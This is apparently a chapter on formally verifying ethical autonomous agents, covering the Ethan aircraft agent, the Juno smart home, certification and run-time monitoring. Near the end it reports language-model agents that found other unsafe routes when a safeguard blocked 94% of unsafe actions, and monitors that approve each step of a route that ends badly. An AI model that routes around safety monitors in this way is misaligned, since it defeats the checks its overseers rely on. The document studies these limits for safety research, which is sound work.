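In the rescue trials, the robot compared five tasks, two from the controller and three from the planner. Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three is enough because the planner adds three, but this leaves out the controller's two. A better argument is that the reasoner compares tasks in pairs, so if it picked the wrong task from five, it should make the same mistake when given only that task and the better one. This is plausible, but it assumes that the code treats a fourth and fifth task like the first three, which AJPF did not check.

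### Whether the checked code ran on the robot

Bremner and colleagues believe they built the first formally verified ethical robot, "in a simple laboratory test scenario". But AJPF checked different code from the code that ran on the robot.

In 2015 the two programs shared only the idea. The e-pucks ran Python code that used potential functions, while AJPF checked a new Java engine with a filter. By 2019 the team was trying to close this gap after finding it hard to extract an accurate model of ethical reasoning from a larger Python program.

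The NAO ran the BDIPython reasoner. For the check, a tool translated the reasoner's rules and comparison functions into Java data structures, and AJPF ran these on a Java version of the reasoning cycle. Because the translation is automatic, a programmer can change the Python and check it again without building a new model by hand. But the programmer has to keep to a restricted style in which, for example, the body of a rule can't contain loops or "if" statements.

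The result still depends on the translator and the Java version of the reasoning cycle being correct. Proving either correct would be hard, because Python has no official formal definition to compare them with. Bremner and colleagues admit that their approach was slow, like program model checking, but did not check the real code. They suggest building a program model checker for Python, or running BDIPython on Jython, a version of Python that runs on a Java virtual machine.

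Even a perfect translation would leave out the code that measures distances and compares them with the thresholds, because the environment supplied those results. The paper's formal definition of a better task is the wrong way round, so a task that brings the person closer to danger counts as better. If the code had the same mistake, AJPF would still prove all three formulas, since they take the comparison results as given. The evidence that the code defines a better task correctly comes from the trials, because a robot with that mistake would not have intercepted anyone.

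The trials and the check also covered slightly different versions of the reasoner. AJPF checked the version used when a human has given a command, with both tie-breakers on. As the paper describes them, the two trials with a command had the tie-breakers off, and the only trial with tie-breakers on had no command.

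## Checking that the ranked principles are the right ones

The checks described so far compare an agent's choices with the agent's own policy. If the policy is wrong, an agent that follows it perfectly will choose badly, and the model checker will report no error. Software engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification and "validation" for checking that it is the right system to build. Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical agents need both, even though people often disagree about what the right system would do.

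### A policy printed backwards

The program listing for the brake-failure scenario in the 2013 paper by Dennis and colleagues accidentally reverses the ranks given in the text. In the listing, damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 4, hitting airport hardware 3, hitting people 2 and hitting a manned aircraft 1. An agent that used these ranks and treated higher ones as worse would consider damage to its own aircraft the worst outcome and a collision with the manned aircraft the least bad. It would go straight on, towards the manned aircraft, because turning left or right risks damaging its own.

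The formulas described earlier, which require that no better option was available, would not reveal the problem if an engineer took the ranks from the same listing. Hitting the manned aircraft would have the lowest rank, so its formula would list all four principles:

```
□(B concern(manned_aircraft) ⇒
     B others_violate([manned_aircraft, people, hardware, own_aircraft]))
```

Both turns violate own_aircraft, which is on the list, so the formula holds. The single rule better_plan_untried would also pass if its ranks came from the agent's policy. An engineer who wrote the formula from the text would list only manned_aircraft, which neither turn violates, so the formula would fail on the first run. Obedience formulas can therefore catch a mistake in the policy only if their ranks come from a separate source.

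The mistake is in the printed listing and isn't evidence of a fault in the software. The paper reports that the aircraft turned left, so the program that ran presumably had its ranks in the right order. A convention in which 1 is worst wouldn't explain the mistake, because the listing for the erratic intruder matches the text. If 1 were worst there, the agent would have returned to base before trying a left turn, but the paper reports that it tried the left turn first.

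The ranking is easy to reverse by mistake because Dennis and Fisher use two notations that run in opposite directions. When they write the general principles as an order, they put f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where f₄ is "do not damage property" and f₁ is "do not harm people", so the largest item is the *least* bad to violate.

### Writing down the right choice first

Dennis and Fisher's remedy is to describe a specific situation, decide what the agent ought to do in it, and check that the agent does it. They did this for the low-fuel aircraft, using the four general principles and adding an empty field to the three landing places from 2013. The model checker tried every combination of available places. It confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field, along with similar properties. In the notation used earlier, the property could be

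□(A land_on_road ⇒ ¬B available(empty_field))

The formula records a person's judgement about two outcomes without using ranks, and the agent has to reach the same judgement from its policy.

Dennis's slides list three ways of varying the aircraft examples. In one check, the plans had no fixed meaning and the model checker tried every combination of violated principles. In another, the plans and their labels were fixed, but the plans could succeed or fail. Both tested whether the agent picked the least unethical plan according to its policy. Only the third, which varied the available plans but fixed their consequences, compared the agent's choices with what people wanted it to do.

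The same method would have caught the reversed ranks. Working by hand through the three brake-failure routes gives these choices:

| Routes the planner offers | Choice with the text's ranks | Choice with the listing's ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right, straight on | Left | Straight on |
| Left, right | Left | Right |
| Left, straight on | Left | Straight on |
| Right, straight on | Right | Straight on |

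With the listing's ranks, the agent chooses wrongly every time it has a choice. Two scenario formulas cover all four rows:

```
□(A go_straight ⇒ (¬B untried_plan(turn_left) ∧ ¬B untried_plan(turn_right)))
□(A turn_right  ⇒ ¬B untried_plan(turn_left))
```

Varying the options matters even in such a small example. If the planner always offered all three routes and the first one the agent tried always worked, the faulty agent would always go straight on, so the formula about turning right would hold vacuously.

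### How much of a ranking a scenario tests

A scenario can only test the principles that its options violate. In Dennis and Fisher's landing scenario, one option harms people, two damage property, and the empty field violates nothing. The results therefore depend only on whether harming people is ranked as worse than damaging property. That is the case in 12 of the 24 strict orders of the four principles, and all 12 would pass, including one that ranked damage to the aircraft as worse than harm to people.

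The brake-failure scenario rules out more orders. For the agent to make the choices in the middle column of the table, hitting a manned aircraft must rank above everything else, and hitting people must rank above hitting hardware. Only 3 of the 24 orders meet both conditions. They differ in where they rank damage to the agent's own aircraft, which the scenario doesn't determine because both turns risk it equally. As noted earlier, the general list and the concrete policy also differ on where to rank this damage.

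To determine a strict order of four principles, an engineer needs three scenarios, each offering a choice between two principles that are adjacent in the ranking. The brake failure example lacks a scenario in which one route damages only the aircraft and another damages only the runway lights. Someone would have to decide which route the aircraft should take, and that would reveal the disagreement between the two lists.

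### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher's main example of a wrong policy comes from a smart home that can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. They wanted it to do both if there was a fire at night, but it did neither.

The home ran on Juno, a system that Dennis and others built from an earlier one called HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents). Juno can apply several ethical theories, and here it used the principle of double effect, which originated in Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. For example, it can allow someone to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, because that person's death is a side effect and does not help save the five. It does not allow someone to push a man in front of the trolley to stop it, because harming him is the means of saving the five.

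Juno's version gives each action and consequence a number called a utility, which is negative if the thing is bad. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action's own utility is not negative.
2. None of its intended consequences has a negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive utility.
4. No negative consequence is the means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

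Condition 4 needs a definition of "means". Juno treats one consequence as the cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. To test this, it switches the first off, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the second disappears.

A simplified version of the model has these rules, where := means "happens exactly when":

```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on ∨ daylight
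people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house
```

The lights being on has a utility of −1 because they use electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The model includes two intentions. Turning on the lights is intended to result in the lights being on, and attempting an evacuation is intended to result in people leaving the house. Dennis and Fisher give no other utilities, so the calculation below assumes they are 0. It also assumes that a fire puts the house in danger.

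At night, with a fire, the conditions come out as follows for turning on the lights and evacuating together:

| Condition | In the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions not negative | Both actions have utility 0 | Holds |
| 2. No negative intention | lights_on is intended and has utility −1 | Fails |
| 3. Some positive intention | The intended consequences have utilities −1 and 0 | Fails |
| 4. No negative means | Without lights_on (−1), people_are_safe (10) would be false | Fails |
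| 5. Positive total | 10 − 1 = 9 | Holds |

The other three options also fail, because condition 5 rules them out. Turning on the lights without evacuating has a total of −1. Attempting to evacuate in the dark gets nobody out, so its total is 0, and doing nothing also has a total of 0.

No option is permissible, so Juno does nothing by default. Doing nothing is also impermissible, but Juno doesn't test its default against the conditions. Ethan would have picked the least bad option, whereas the principle of double effect can only be used to veto options. The earlier objection to vetoes applies here, because doing nothing isn't safe when it leaves people in a burning house.

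Dennis and Fisher blame only condition 4. They had not fully understood that the principle forbids any bad consequence that serves as a means, even one as minor as using some electricity. Condition 2 also fails as long as the model treats the lights as both intended and bad. Condition 3 probably fails because the model was simplified for print, and listing people's safety as an intended consequence of evacuating would fix this.

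With that change, the house evacuates by day, when nobody needs the lights, but not at night. An engineer who tested it at noon would find nothing wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe the scenario property they tried to verify as covering day, night and anything else in the background, so checking it exposes the fault.

### Repairing the model

It is hard to say what the repair should be. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues suggest engineering the model so that the use of electricity is either unintended or not harmful. Dennis and Fisher are leaning towards making the use of electricity a separate, downstream consequence of the lights being on. Assuming that safety counts as intended, the changes have these effects:

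| Change to the model | Condition 2 | Condition 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights are no longer an intended consequence | Holds | Fails | 9 |
| Lights have utility 0 | Holds | Holds | 10 |
| Lights have utility 0, but cause electricity use, with utility −1 | Holds | Holds | 9 |

Removing the intention is not enough, because the lights are still a bad thing that brings about a good one. Setting their utility to 0 gets people out of the house, but the house then has no reason to save electricity. The downstream version still counts the electricity use as bad and meets every condition, because people would still be able to see if the lights used no power.

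The downstream version is also worrying because a modeller could use it to excuse pushing the man in front of the trolley, by writing that his weight stops the trolley and that his death is a downstream consequence of the collision. A modeller therefore has to decide which harms can be separated from the events that cause them, and this is an ethical decision, though it looks technical. Juno's developers could not agree on a repair, which is partly why they left the example out of their first paper about the system.

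An earlier version of the model, in Dennis's slides, also assigns a utility of −1 to people leaving the house. If leaving is the goal of evacuating, that version forbids evacuation even in daylight, because the house would be intending something bad. Small differences between versions of the same example therefore change both when the house fails and which condition it breaks.

### Values that change with the context

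The first paper about Juno was Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, from 2021. Its main subject is how an agent's values should change with its circumstances. Ethan, as described earlier, has a separate ranked list for each context. Juno has one default model and a set of updates, each with a guard like those on an agent's plans. In each cycle, Juno:

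1. takes in new percepts and draws conclusions from them;
2. goes back to the default model and applies every update whose guard is true;
3. asks its ethical reasoner which actions are permissible under the updated model;
4. picks one of them and carries it out.

One of the paper's examples is a house that turns lights off to save energy. Having the lights off has a utility of 1. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, turning the lights off would give 1 − 10 = −9, so the house leaves them on. It gives 1 at night and also during the day, when people can see without the lights, so the house turns them off.

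Another update removes a problem found in the slides. Leaving the house normally has a small negative utility, and this update sets it to 0 when there is a fire.

Several updates can apply at once, as when there is a fire at night. Dennis and colleagues require that two updates that could apply together never give different values to the same thing, so the order in which Juno applies them makes no difference. This avoids Ethan's problem with overlapping contexts, but only by forbidding conflicting updates. A designer who thinks that two contexts call for different values has to resolve the conflict before Juno will accept the updates. Dennis and colleagues leave conflicting contexts to future work.

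The researchers built two versions of the smart home. The utilitarian version chooses the option whose consequences have the highest total utility. On the fire model above, it would turn on the lights and evacuate, for a total of 9. The Kantian version follows Immanuel Kant's rule against using a person merely as a means. In Juno's terms, if an action affects someone on the way to its goal, the goal must also benefit that person. The paper's example is a games console that keeps noisy children quiet. The Kantian house will switch it on so that a parent can wrap Christmas presents, because the children benefit from the presents. It won't switch it on just so that the parent can watch television, though the utilitarian house will.

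The Kantian rule can only veto, so on a quiet evening it is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. For their tests, the researchers added the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions that the Kantian rule allows. They then checked both versions against

□(B fire ⇒ ◇D evacuate)

where D means that the agent has attempted the action. AJPF let the contexts change in every possible combination and sequence, and the formula held for both.

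This is a scenario property, and it is stronger than a list of test cases because it covers every context in the model. However, like other formulas with ◇, it sets no deadline. It also requires only an attempt to evacuate, and under the rules in the 2024 model, an attempt in the dark gets nobody out of the house. A house that made only that attempt would still satisfy the formula. A further property could require that whenever the agent believes there is a fire at night, it eventually turns on the lights. The Kantian result also depends on the utilitarian reasoner, which made the final choice.

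Dennis and colleagues expect the people who live in such a house to change its values occasionally, for example when they change their minds about how long children should spend on games. They could set many of these values by trial and error, but not the ones that matter in a fire. If a change broke the fire property, the counterexample would show them a situation in which the house did not evacuate them, which is easier to understand than a table of utilities.

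### Is approval by the people affected enough?

In systems like Ethan and Juno, the values are written out, so the people affected could read and approve them. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home as a counterexample to the argument that such a system is therefore "correct by construction" and needs no further verification. The model looked straightforward, and they think many people would miss the problem even if they read the rules in ordinary language. Each line of the model is reasonable by itself. Lights do use electricity, and people do need to see to get out. The fault appears only when the five conditions are applied to all the lines together.

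A ranking stated in ordinary language can be misread. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) reports that Germany's transport ministry planned a basic ethical policy for car designers, under which property damage "takes always precedence over personal injury". The ministry surely meant that a car should damage property to avoid injuring people. But a programmer who treated the sentence as a ranking could rank property damage higher, the same reversal as in the 2013 listing. Asking people to approve a concrete statement, such as "the car will hit a parked van to avoid a pedestrian", leaves much less room for error.

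In a paper with Nallur and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu defend a stronger form of correctness by construction. They would choose an ethical theory, write it in formal logic and build it into the machine's operating system. The machine would act only on conclusions it had proved, and a checker could confirm every step of every proof. Dennis replies in the same paper that people still have to tell the system what each action causes and which consequences count as intended or harmful, and that they can get this wrong. The smart home's reasoning was valid, since turning on the lights was impermissible under its model. Despite their disagreement, the three and their co-authors conclude that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring after deployment are all currently essential.

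Another response to the smart home example is to collect people's requirements more carefully before building anything. Dennis and Fisher say this isn't always possible, because some systems may learn their users' values while running. They suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios and warn people if the result conflicts with ordinary ethics. Whether this is practical depends on the agent's size. The intruder checks took under half a minute per formula, but checking the robot governor with three tasks took about three days, which is too slow for rules that might change every evening.

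### Cases without an agreed answer

A scenario property needs a right answer to check against, but some ethical questions have no answer that everybody accepts. In the trolley problem, people disagree about whether to divert the trolley, and small changes to the story alter their judgements. Dennis and Fisher call this an obvious challenge to verification.

But engineers can check some cases without having an answer to every case. Hardly anybody thinks a house should ignore a fire, or that an aircraft should land on a road when there is an empty field. Dennis's slides class overriding safety concerns and legal constraints as "sanity checking", separate from detailed scenarios. Checking these properties rules out badly wrong policies without choosing between reasonable ones.

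This leaves the real dilemmas unchecked, and those are the cases where designers most want a ranking. For those cases, the model checker can show that the agent follows its designers' policy, but not that the policy is a good one. An engineer could still use the model checker to list every combination of options in which the aircraft chooses to risk hitting a person, and give that list to the people who have to approve the policy.

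### Who chooses the scenarios

If the people who wrote the policy also write the scenarios, they may make the same mistakes in both. The smart home example suggests that this is less of a problem for slips. Dennis and her colleagues wrote both the model and the fire property, and the property still failed, because it is easier to say that a house should be evacuated than to work out what five conditions imply.

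Model checking can miss problems that nobody thought to include in a scenario. The general list of principles includes "do not harm animals", but none of the three concrete policies from 2013 mentions animals, and none of the four landing places in 2024 has any. If the "empty" field contained cows, the planner would have to label landing there as harming animals, and no scenario checks what the aircraft would do then. Checking every combination of the four existing options doesn't cover this case. Dennis accepts a version of this point in the paper by Nallur and colleagues, where she says that model checking can be seen as a kind of testing because it covers only finitely many states. She values it because it explores every path through a scenario automatically, but a person still has to supply the scenario.

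Outsiders could supply some of the example scenarios. Charisi and colleagues identify three groups with an interest in how a system behaves: its designers, its users, and the regulators and insurers who have to deal with the results. They suggest that such scenarios could be one way to write down ethical requirements, alongside formal rules and large sets of test cases. Scenarios are practical because a pilot or a nurse can describe a situation and the right response without knowing any logic. Shared collections would also help, but Dennis says the existing ones are small and ad hoc.

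### Whose values count

Different people can also want different answers to the same scenario. Nallur and colleagues describe a robot with a camera that lets relatives and carers visit an elderly person remotely. If the person is in the bedroom, the carer may need to see them, while the person expects privacy. A model checker could prove the clear scenario property "the camera stays off in the bedroom", but the carer might think it is the wrong property. Nallur proposes recording the preferences of the people affected for each kind of situation and letting the machine follow them when its principles conflict. He reports that medical experts and caregivers point to measurable facts about a case that decide which value should come first. This helps when the people affected agree about those facts, but when they don't, somebody still has to decide whose preference wins.

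Dennis and colleagues raise the same difficulty in the ethics statement of the Juno paper. They ask who gets consulted and who is left out, when society's values should override an individual's, and what protection there is if the encoded values are wrong, but they don't claim to answer these questions. Their system does let the household set its own values for lights and games, while a fixed property, such as the one about fire, holds whatever the household chooses. Charisi and colleagues add that any choice of principles settles old philosophical disputes "in an ad-hoc way", and that the easiest theory to program may not be the one people trust most.

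Somebody could also write a bad policy on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, argue that building ethical robots inevitably makes it possible to build unethical ones. Changing four numbers would make Ethan unethical, as the reversed listing shows, and the altered agent would pass every obedience check written from its own policy. Dennis and colleagues accept that Juno has the same weakness, but think that writing values out openly makes it harder to deploy a deliberately unethical system. That protection works only if somebody outside the company can read the values. The 2013 design already hides the aircraft's ranking from the planner, and an operator who also hid it from everyone else would remove the protection.

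## Using the result as evidence

A manufacturer that calls an aircraft's agent "verified ethical" may mean only that AJPF found no execution that violated one formula in one simulated environment. This can be good evidence, but only about the part of the aircraft that the check covered. A regulator, insurer or buyer can identify that part by asking six questions.

Suppose a manufacturer relied on the erratic-intruder check of 2013 to claim that its aircraft always takes the least bad way out of a near-collision. The questions and the missing evidence would look like this:

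| Question | What the 2013 check covers | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which program? | The intruder agent only | A check of every agent program on the aircraft, repeated after each change |
| Which property? | Four formulas, which let one wrong choice through | The single formula □¬B better_plan_untried, vacuity tests, and a formula that requires the agent to act |
| Which environment? | One intruder that may appear or vanish at any time | A list of the percepts covered, flight simulation, and monitors that watch for anything else |
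| Which annotations? | Three plans with fixed labels | A check with every combination of labels, and separate tests of the planner that writes them |
| Which policy? | Four principles in the designers' own ranking | Scenario properties from people who did not write the ranking |
| Which code on the vehicle? | The Ethan prototype on AJPF's virtual machine | The same source code on board, and tests on the aircraft's own computer |

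The questions are in this order because a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones irrelevant. For example, a carefully chosen policy does not help if the aircraft runs a newer program than the one AJPF checked.

A manufacturer that can't answer every question can still make a narrower claim, such as that the agent never picks a plan when it believes it has a better untried one, given the planner's labels, the company's ranking and a published list of percepts. This is less impressive than "verified ethical", but a reader can tell what would make it false.

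### An aircraft checked against the Rules of the Air

Ethan treats its ordinary plans as ethical because earlier work had checked such plans against the Rules of the Air. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger study of this kind. Its Gwendolen agent, the Executive, flies a simulated aircraft through eleven phases, from waiting at the airport ramp to taxiing in at the destination. The agent polls seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensor, the route planner and the detect-and-avoid sensor. Polling stops the subsystems from flooding the agent with information and keeps the number of states down.

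The team wrote 23 requirements as formulas. Eight come from the Rules of the Air. The other fifteen come from interviews with experts and describe airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

Some of the translations lean heavily on other parts of the aircraft. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The formula for it is

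□(B intruder_aircraft ⇒ ◇B flight_phase(emergency_avoid))

This means that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder on a collision course, it eventually believes it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. The formula doesn't mention turning right, because the team assumes that the planner will supply a route to the right. The same formula stands for two other rules, which require a commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft. Webster and colleagues argue that this is enough, since changing phase is the only thing the Executive can do about an intruder. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence for all three rules depends on one check and on trusting the planner.

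In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster used formulas that do mention direction. Simplified, two of them are:

```
□(B object_approaching ⇒ B direction(right))
□((B changing_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right))
```

The first is the head-on rule, which requires a right turn, and the second requires aircraft near an aerodrome to turn left unless told otherwise. An aircraft that met another head-on while changing heading near an aerodrome could not satisfy both. Fisher, Dennis and Webster's agent passed both checks, presumably because it never counted an avoidance turn as a change of heading. They mention that this kind of work can reveal inconsistencies in the rules. An engineer who finds one has to decide which rule takes priority, and can record that decision in an ethical policy.

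### Combining the check with flight simulation

Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and Webster and colleagues also applied it to other aircraft. When the environment only sends percepts, "500 feet" is an alert that the sensor may or may not raise. The team therefore built a second environment that tracks the positions of the Executive's aircraft and an intruder flying straight at it. With the sensor's range fixed at 20,000 feet, this environment has a single execution, and the team concedes that checking it might seem little different from testing it. They then varied the range over 1,001 values between about 16,700 and 20,000 feet, and the rule held for all of them.

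They also flew the same encounter in a flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the aircraft came within 820 feet of each other in the simulator, but only within 1,129 feet in AJPF's environment. One reason was that aircraft in AJPF's environment changed heading instantly. When the team added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the distance fell to 929 feet. They then repeated the check, and the rule still held.

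The remaining error of 109 feet is on the unsafe side, because the simulator brings the aircraft closer together than AJPF's environment does. The comparison used the longest sensor range, which gives the aircraft the most time to turn. Scaling the distances by hand to the shortest range gives separations of roughly 740 feet in the corrected environment and 630 in the simulator. The rule therefore probably holds in the simulator too, but with a smaller margin than AJPF's result suggests. These results don't cover an intruder that changes course, which is the case Ethan's ranked principles were for.

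AJPF also found a fault that the simulated flights had missed because the team always gave the aircraft enough fuel. One airmanship formula requires the Executive to eventually delete any fuel reading it believes. The Executive took readings at three points in a flight but deleted them at only two, so it could hold an old reading alongside the current one. It might then have approved a route that the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to complete. AJPF reported the failure in under six minutes, after 28 states. The repaired program passed in just under two hours, after 365 states.

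### What regulators have accepted

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, define certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. They stress that a certificate means the system counts as "safe enough", not that it is safe. In aviation, the probability of a catastrophic failure typically has to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A pass from AJPF doesn't give a probability of failure, so it can help show that a system meets this target but isn't enough on its own.

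Existing aviation rules are also written for aircraft with pilots. Webster and colleagues point out that a manufacturer of unmanned aircraft must get approval for functions that the regulations assign to the pilot on board. UK guidance from 2010 required unmanned aircraft to be no less safe than manned ones, to behave equivalently, and to be transparent to other airspace users. In 2011 the International Civil Aviation Organization called a remote pilot "essential" for flying near other civil aircraft. Webster and colleagues assume that a remote pilot could always take over from the Executive.

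Fisher, Dennis and Webster see an advantage in having an agent make the decisions. A safety case for a manned aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will try to stay safe, whereas engineers can examine an agent's choices in detail.

Aviation standards already accept formal methods as one source of evidence about software. The main standard, DO-178C, gives them more attention than its predecessor did and has a supplement on them, DO-333. But a regulator also has to trust the tool. Webster and colleagues say that AJPF would have to go through a rigorous tool qualification process before authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration could accept its results.

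None of the studies discussed here, up to 2026, reports that AJPF has passed that process or that a regulator has certified a vehicle on the basis of an ethical check. In 2018 Fisher and colleagues wrote that standards generally ignored autonomy, with a few exceptions, such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) reported no clear path for certifying a vehicle to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots, and proposed a preliminary method for one such decision, choosing a landing site. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposed only a roadmap towards guidelines. Unless a manufacturer can show otherwise, a buyer should treat "verified ethical" as the manufacturer's own evidence, not a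 regulator's finding.

### Choosing between kinds of evidence

Fisher, Dennis and Webster match the evidence to the layers of the vehicle. They recommend formal verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for the controllers, and real-world tests for the hardware. In practice the choice depends on what might go wrong:

| Method | Better choice when |
|---|---|
| Model checking | The danger is an unusual order of events, and the agent reacts to few enough facts to search them all |
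| Testing on the real vehicle | The question is whether sensors, motors or labels are accurate |
| Simulation | Distances, speeds or timing decide the outcome |
| Run-time monitoring | An assumption may stop being true after deployment, and the vehicle has a safe way to respond |
| Theorem proving | The claim covers infinitely many cases, and the component rarely changes |

**Simulation.** A simulation is weak evidence if the simulated agent differs from the real one. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* that developers often maintain one version of a BDI agent for the simulator and another for deployment, and the two can become different over time. They connected JaKtA, a framework for writing BDI agents, to Alchemist, a general-purpose simulator, so that the same agent program can run in simulation and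 on a real system.

In a discrete-event simulation, time jumps from one event to the next, so the developer must decide how much of the agent's reasoning counts as one event. If a whole reasoning cycle is one event, nothing else can happen between sensing and acting. Baiardi and colleagues tested different choices on a simulated group of drones and found that some could give misleading results. The satellite checks described earlier make a similar simplification. Running those agents in a finer-grained simulation would be a good way to look for faults that AJPF's environment leaves out.

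**Run-time monitoring.** A monitor like the cruise control agent's suits assumptions that a check relies on but can't prove. In one example from Fisher and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft must report its status to the ground at least once per second:

□◇≤1 send(flight_status, user)

The aircraft also has a description of its own parts, in which the antenna is working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the aircraft detects damage to the antenna, the monitor concludes that the aircraft can't send and so has failed the requirement, and reports this to the agent. This doesn't follow, because a faulty antenna means only that the aircraft can't send or can't receive, and it might still be able to send. Fisher and colleagues consider this case afterwards, and leave the agent to work out whether the aircraft can still meet the requirement. But if an engineer connected the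 monitor directly to an emergency landing, the aircraft could make one after losing only its ability to receive.

For the intruder agent, useful monitors would watch for a second intruder or a planner reply with no plans, since the 2013 check included neither. A monitor can only report that an assumption has failed, so the engineers must also decide what the aircraft does next. Fisher and colleagues expect to write their first monitors by hand, because extracting the assumptions automatically from long, informal safety documents would be extremely complex.

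Monitoring matters more for agents that learn. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment aren't enough for an agent that acquires new beliefs and objectives, because nobody can fully predict the events it will face. Her agents check selected properties of their own behaviour as they run and can repair themselves, which may include replacing a software component. Such a repair could invalidate an earlier verification, because AJPF didn't check the repaired program. Engineers could avoid this by listing the permitted replacements in advance and checking the agent with each one.

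Theorem proving takes expert effort, so it makes most sense for a part that many agents share and that seldom changes, such as an interpreter. Costantini and her collaborators formalised the interpreter for DALI, another logic-based agent language, and proved that it follows the language's definition. Gwendolen's interpreter still lacks such a proof.

**Questioning the agent.** An inspector who doesn't read temporal logic may prefer to ask the agent about its choices. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. If an inspector asked it "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", the rover would try out the instruction internally, without moving, and answer that the waypoint is closer to a storage drum than its rules allow. An Ethan agent could answer similar questions about its ranking, for example by listing what an emergency landing would violate.

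Questions can't replace a search of every execution, because each one tests only one case. They do let inspectors try cases that the engineers didn't think of, and check whether the rule in the program is the one the engineers intended. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a design that nobody had yet built. It would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, and AJPF would then have to check the agent on the changed interpreter.

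### When a learned model proposes the plans

Ethan gets its emergency plans from an outside planner, and a manufacturer could use a language model as that planner. The AJPF check would then cover only the selector, the part of the agent that compares labelled plans and picks one. It would not show that the model had proposed a good plan or labelled its plans correctly.

With three plans and four principles, the model must make twelve judgements about whether a plan violates a principle. If it got each one right 95% of the time, independently, it would get all twelve right only 54% of the time. Many of the errors wouldn't change the agent's choice, but missing labels are especially dangerous because the plan order ranks a plan with no labels above every labelled plan. The agent therefore favours a plan whose dangers the model has overlooked.

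*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for agents built on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Labelling a route with the principles it violates also requires a model to turn a description of a situation into formal facts, but it is a simpler task, so these figures don't estimate how often the labels would be wrong.

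Blocking unsafe actions doesn't solve the problem either. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a safeguard blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Ethan chooses between plans instead of blocking them, but if every plan the model generates is bad, the agent will still carry out the least bad one.

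The steps in a generated plan can also cause trouble. In the brake-failure program, if a generated plan deleted the belief that the brakes have failed, the ordinary take-off plans would become available again. The 2013 check couldn't reveal this because it used a fixed set of plans. A manufacturer could prevent it by having the agent accept only plans built from a fixed list of actions and reject any plan that changes the agent's beliefs or goals directly.

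Getting the labels from a different source would also help. The robot governors described earlier simulate each option to predict its consequences, and an aircraft could do the same with the model's proposals. Engineers could then test the labelling on situations with known outcomes. They should report missing labels separately from unnecessary ones, because a missing label can make a dangerous plan look safe, while an unnecessary one usually makes a plan look worse than it is.

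Monitoring the aircraft in flight would catch some of the remaining errors. Dantas and colleagues call run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on agents built on language models. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. However, its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, so a monitor might approve each step of a route that ends badly. Dantas and colleagues also gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so further studies may well produce very different figures.

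### Doubts about program proofs in general

Some critics doubt that program verification can deserve much trust. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it, use the result and find the mistakes. They said proofs about programs never earn this kind of trust, because they are so long and tedious that hardly anybody reads them.

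Model checking partly avoids the objection, because AJPF does the search and nobody has to read a long proof. Other people can repeat the check if they have the program, the environment and the formulas. But people still have to read all three, and few outside the group that built AJPF appear to have done so closely. More readers would catch mistakes like the reversed ranks in the 2013 listing and the formulas that don't match their explanations. If a manufacturer keeps its formulas secret, outsiders can't check them for such mistakes.

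The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. Only observation can show that the machine behaves as the proof assumes, so a proof can't guarantee what a real system will do. The problem is worse for an aircraft, because its sensors, its engines and the weather are also outside the proof.

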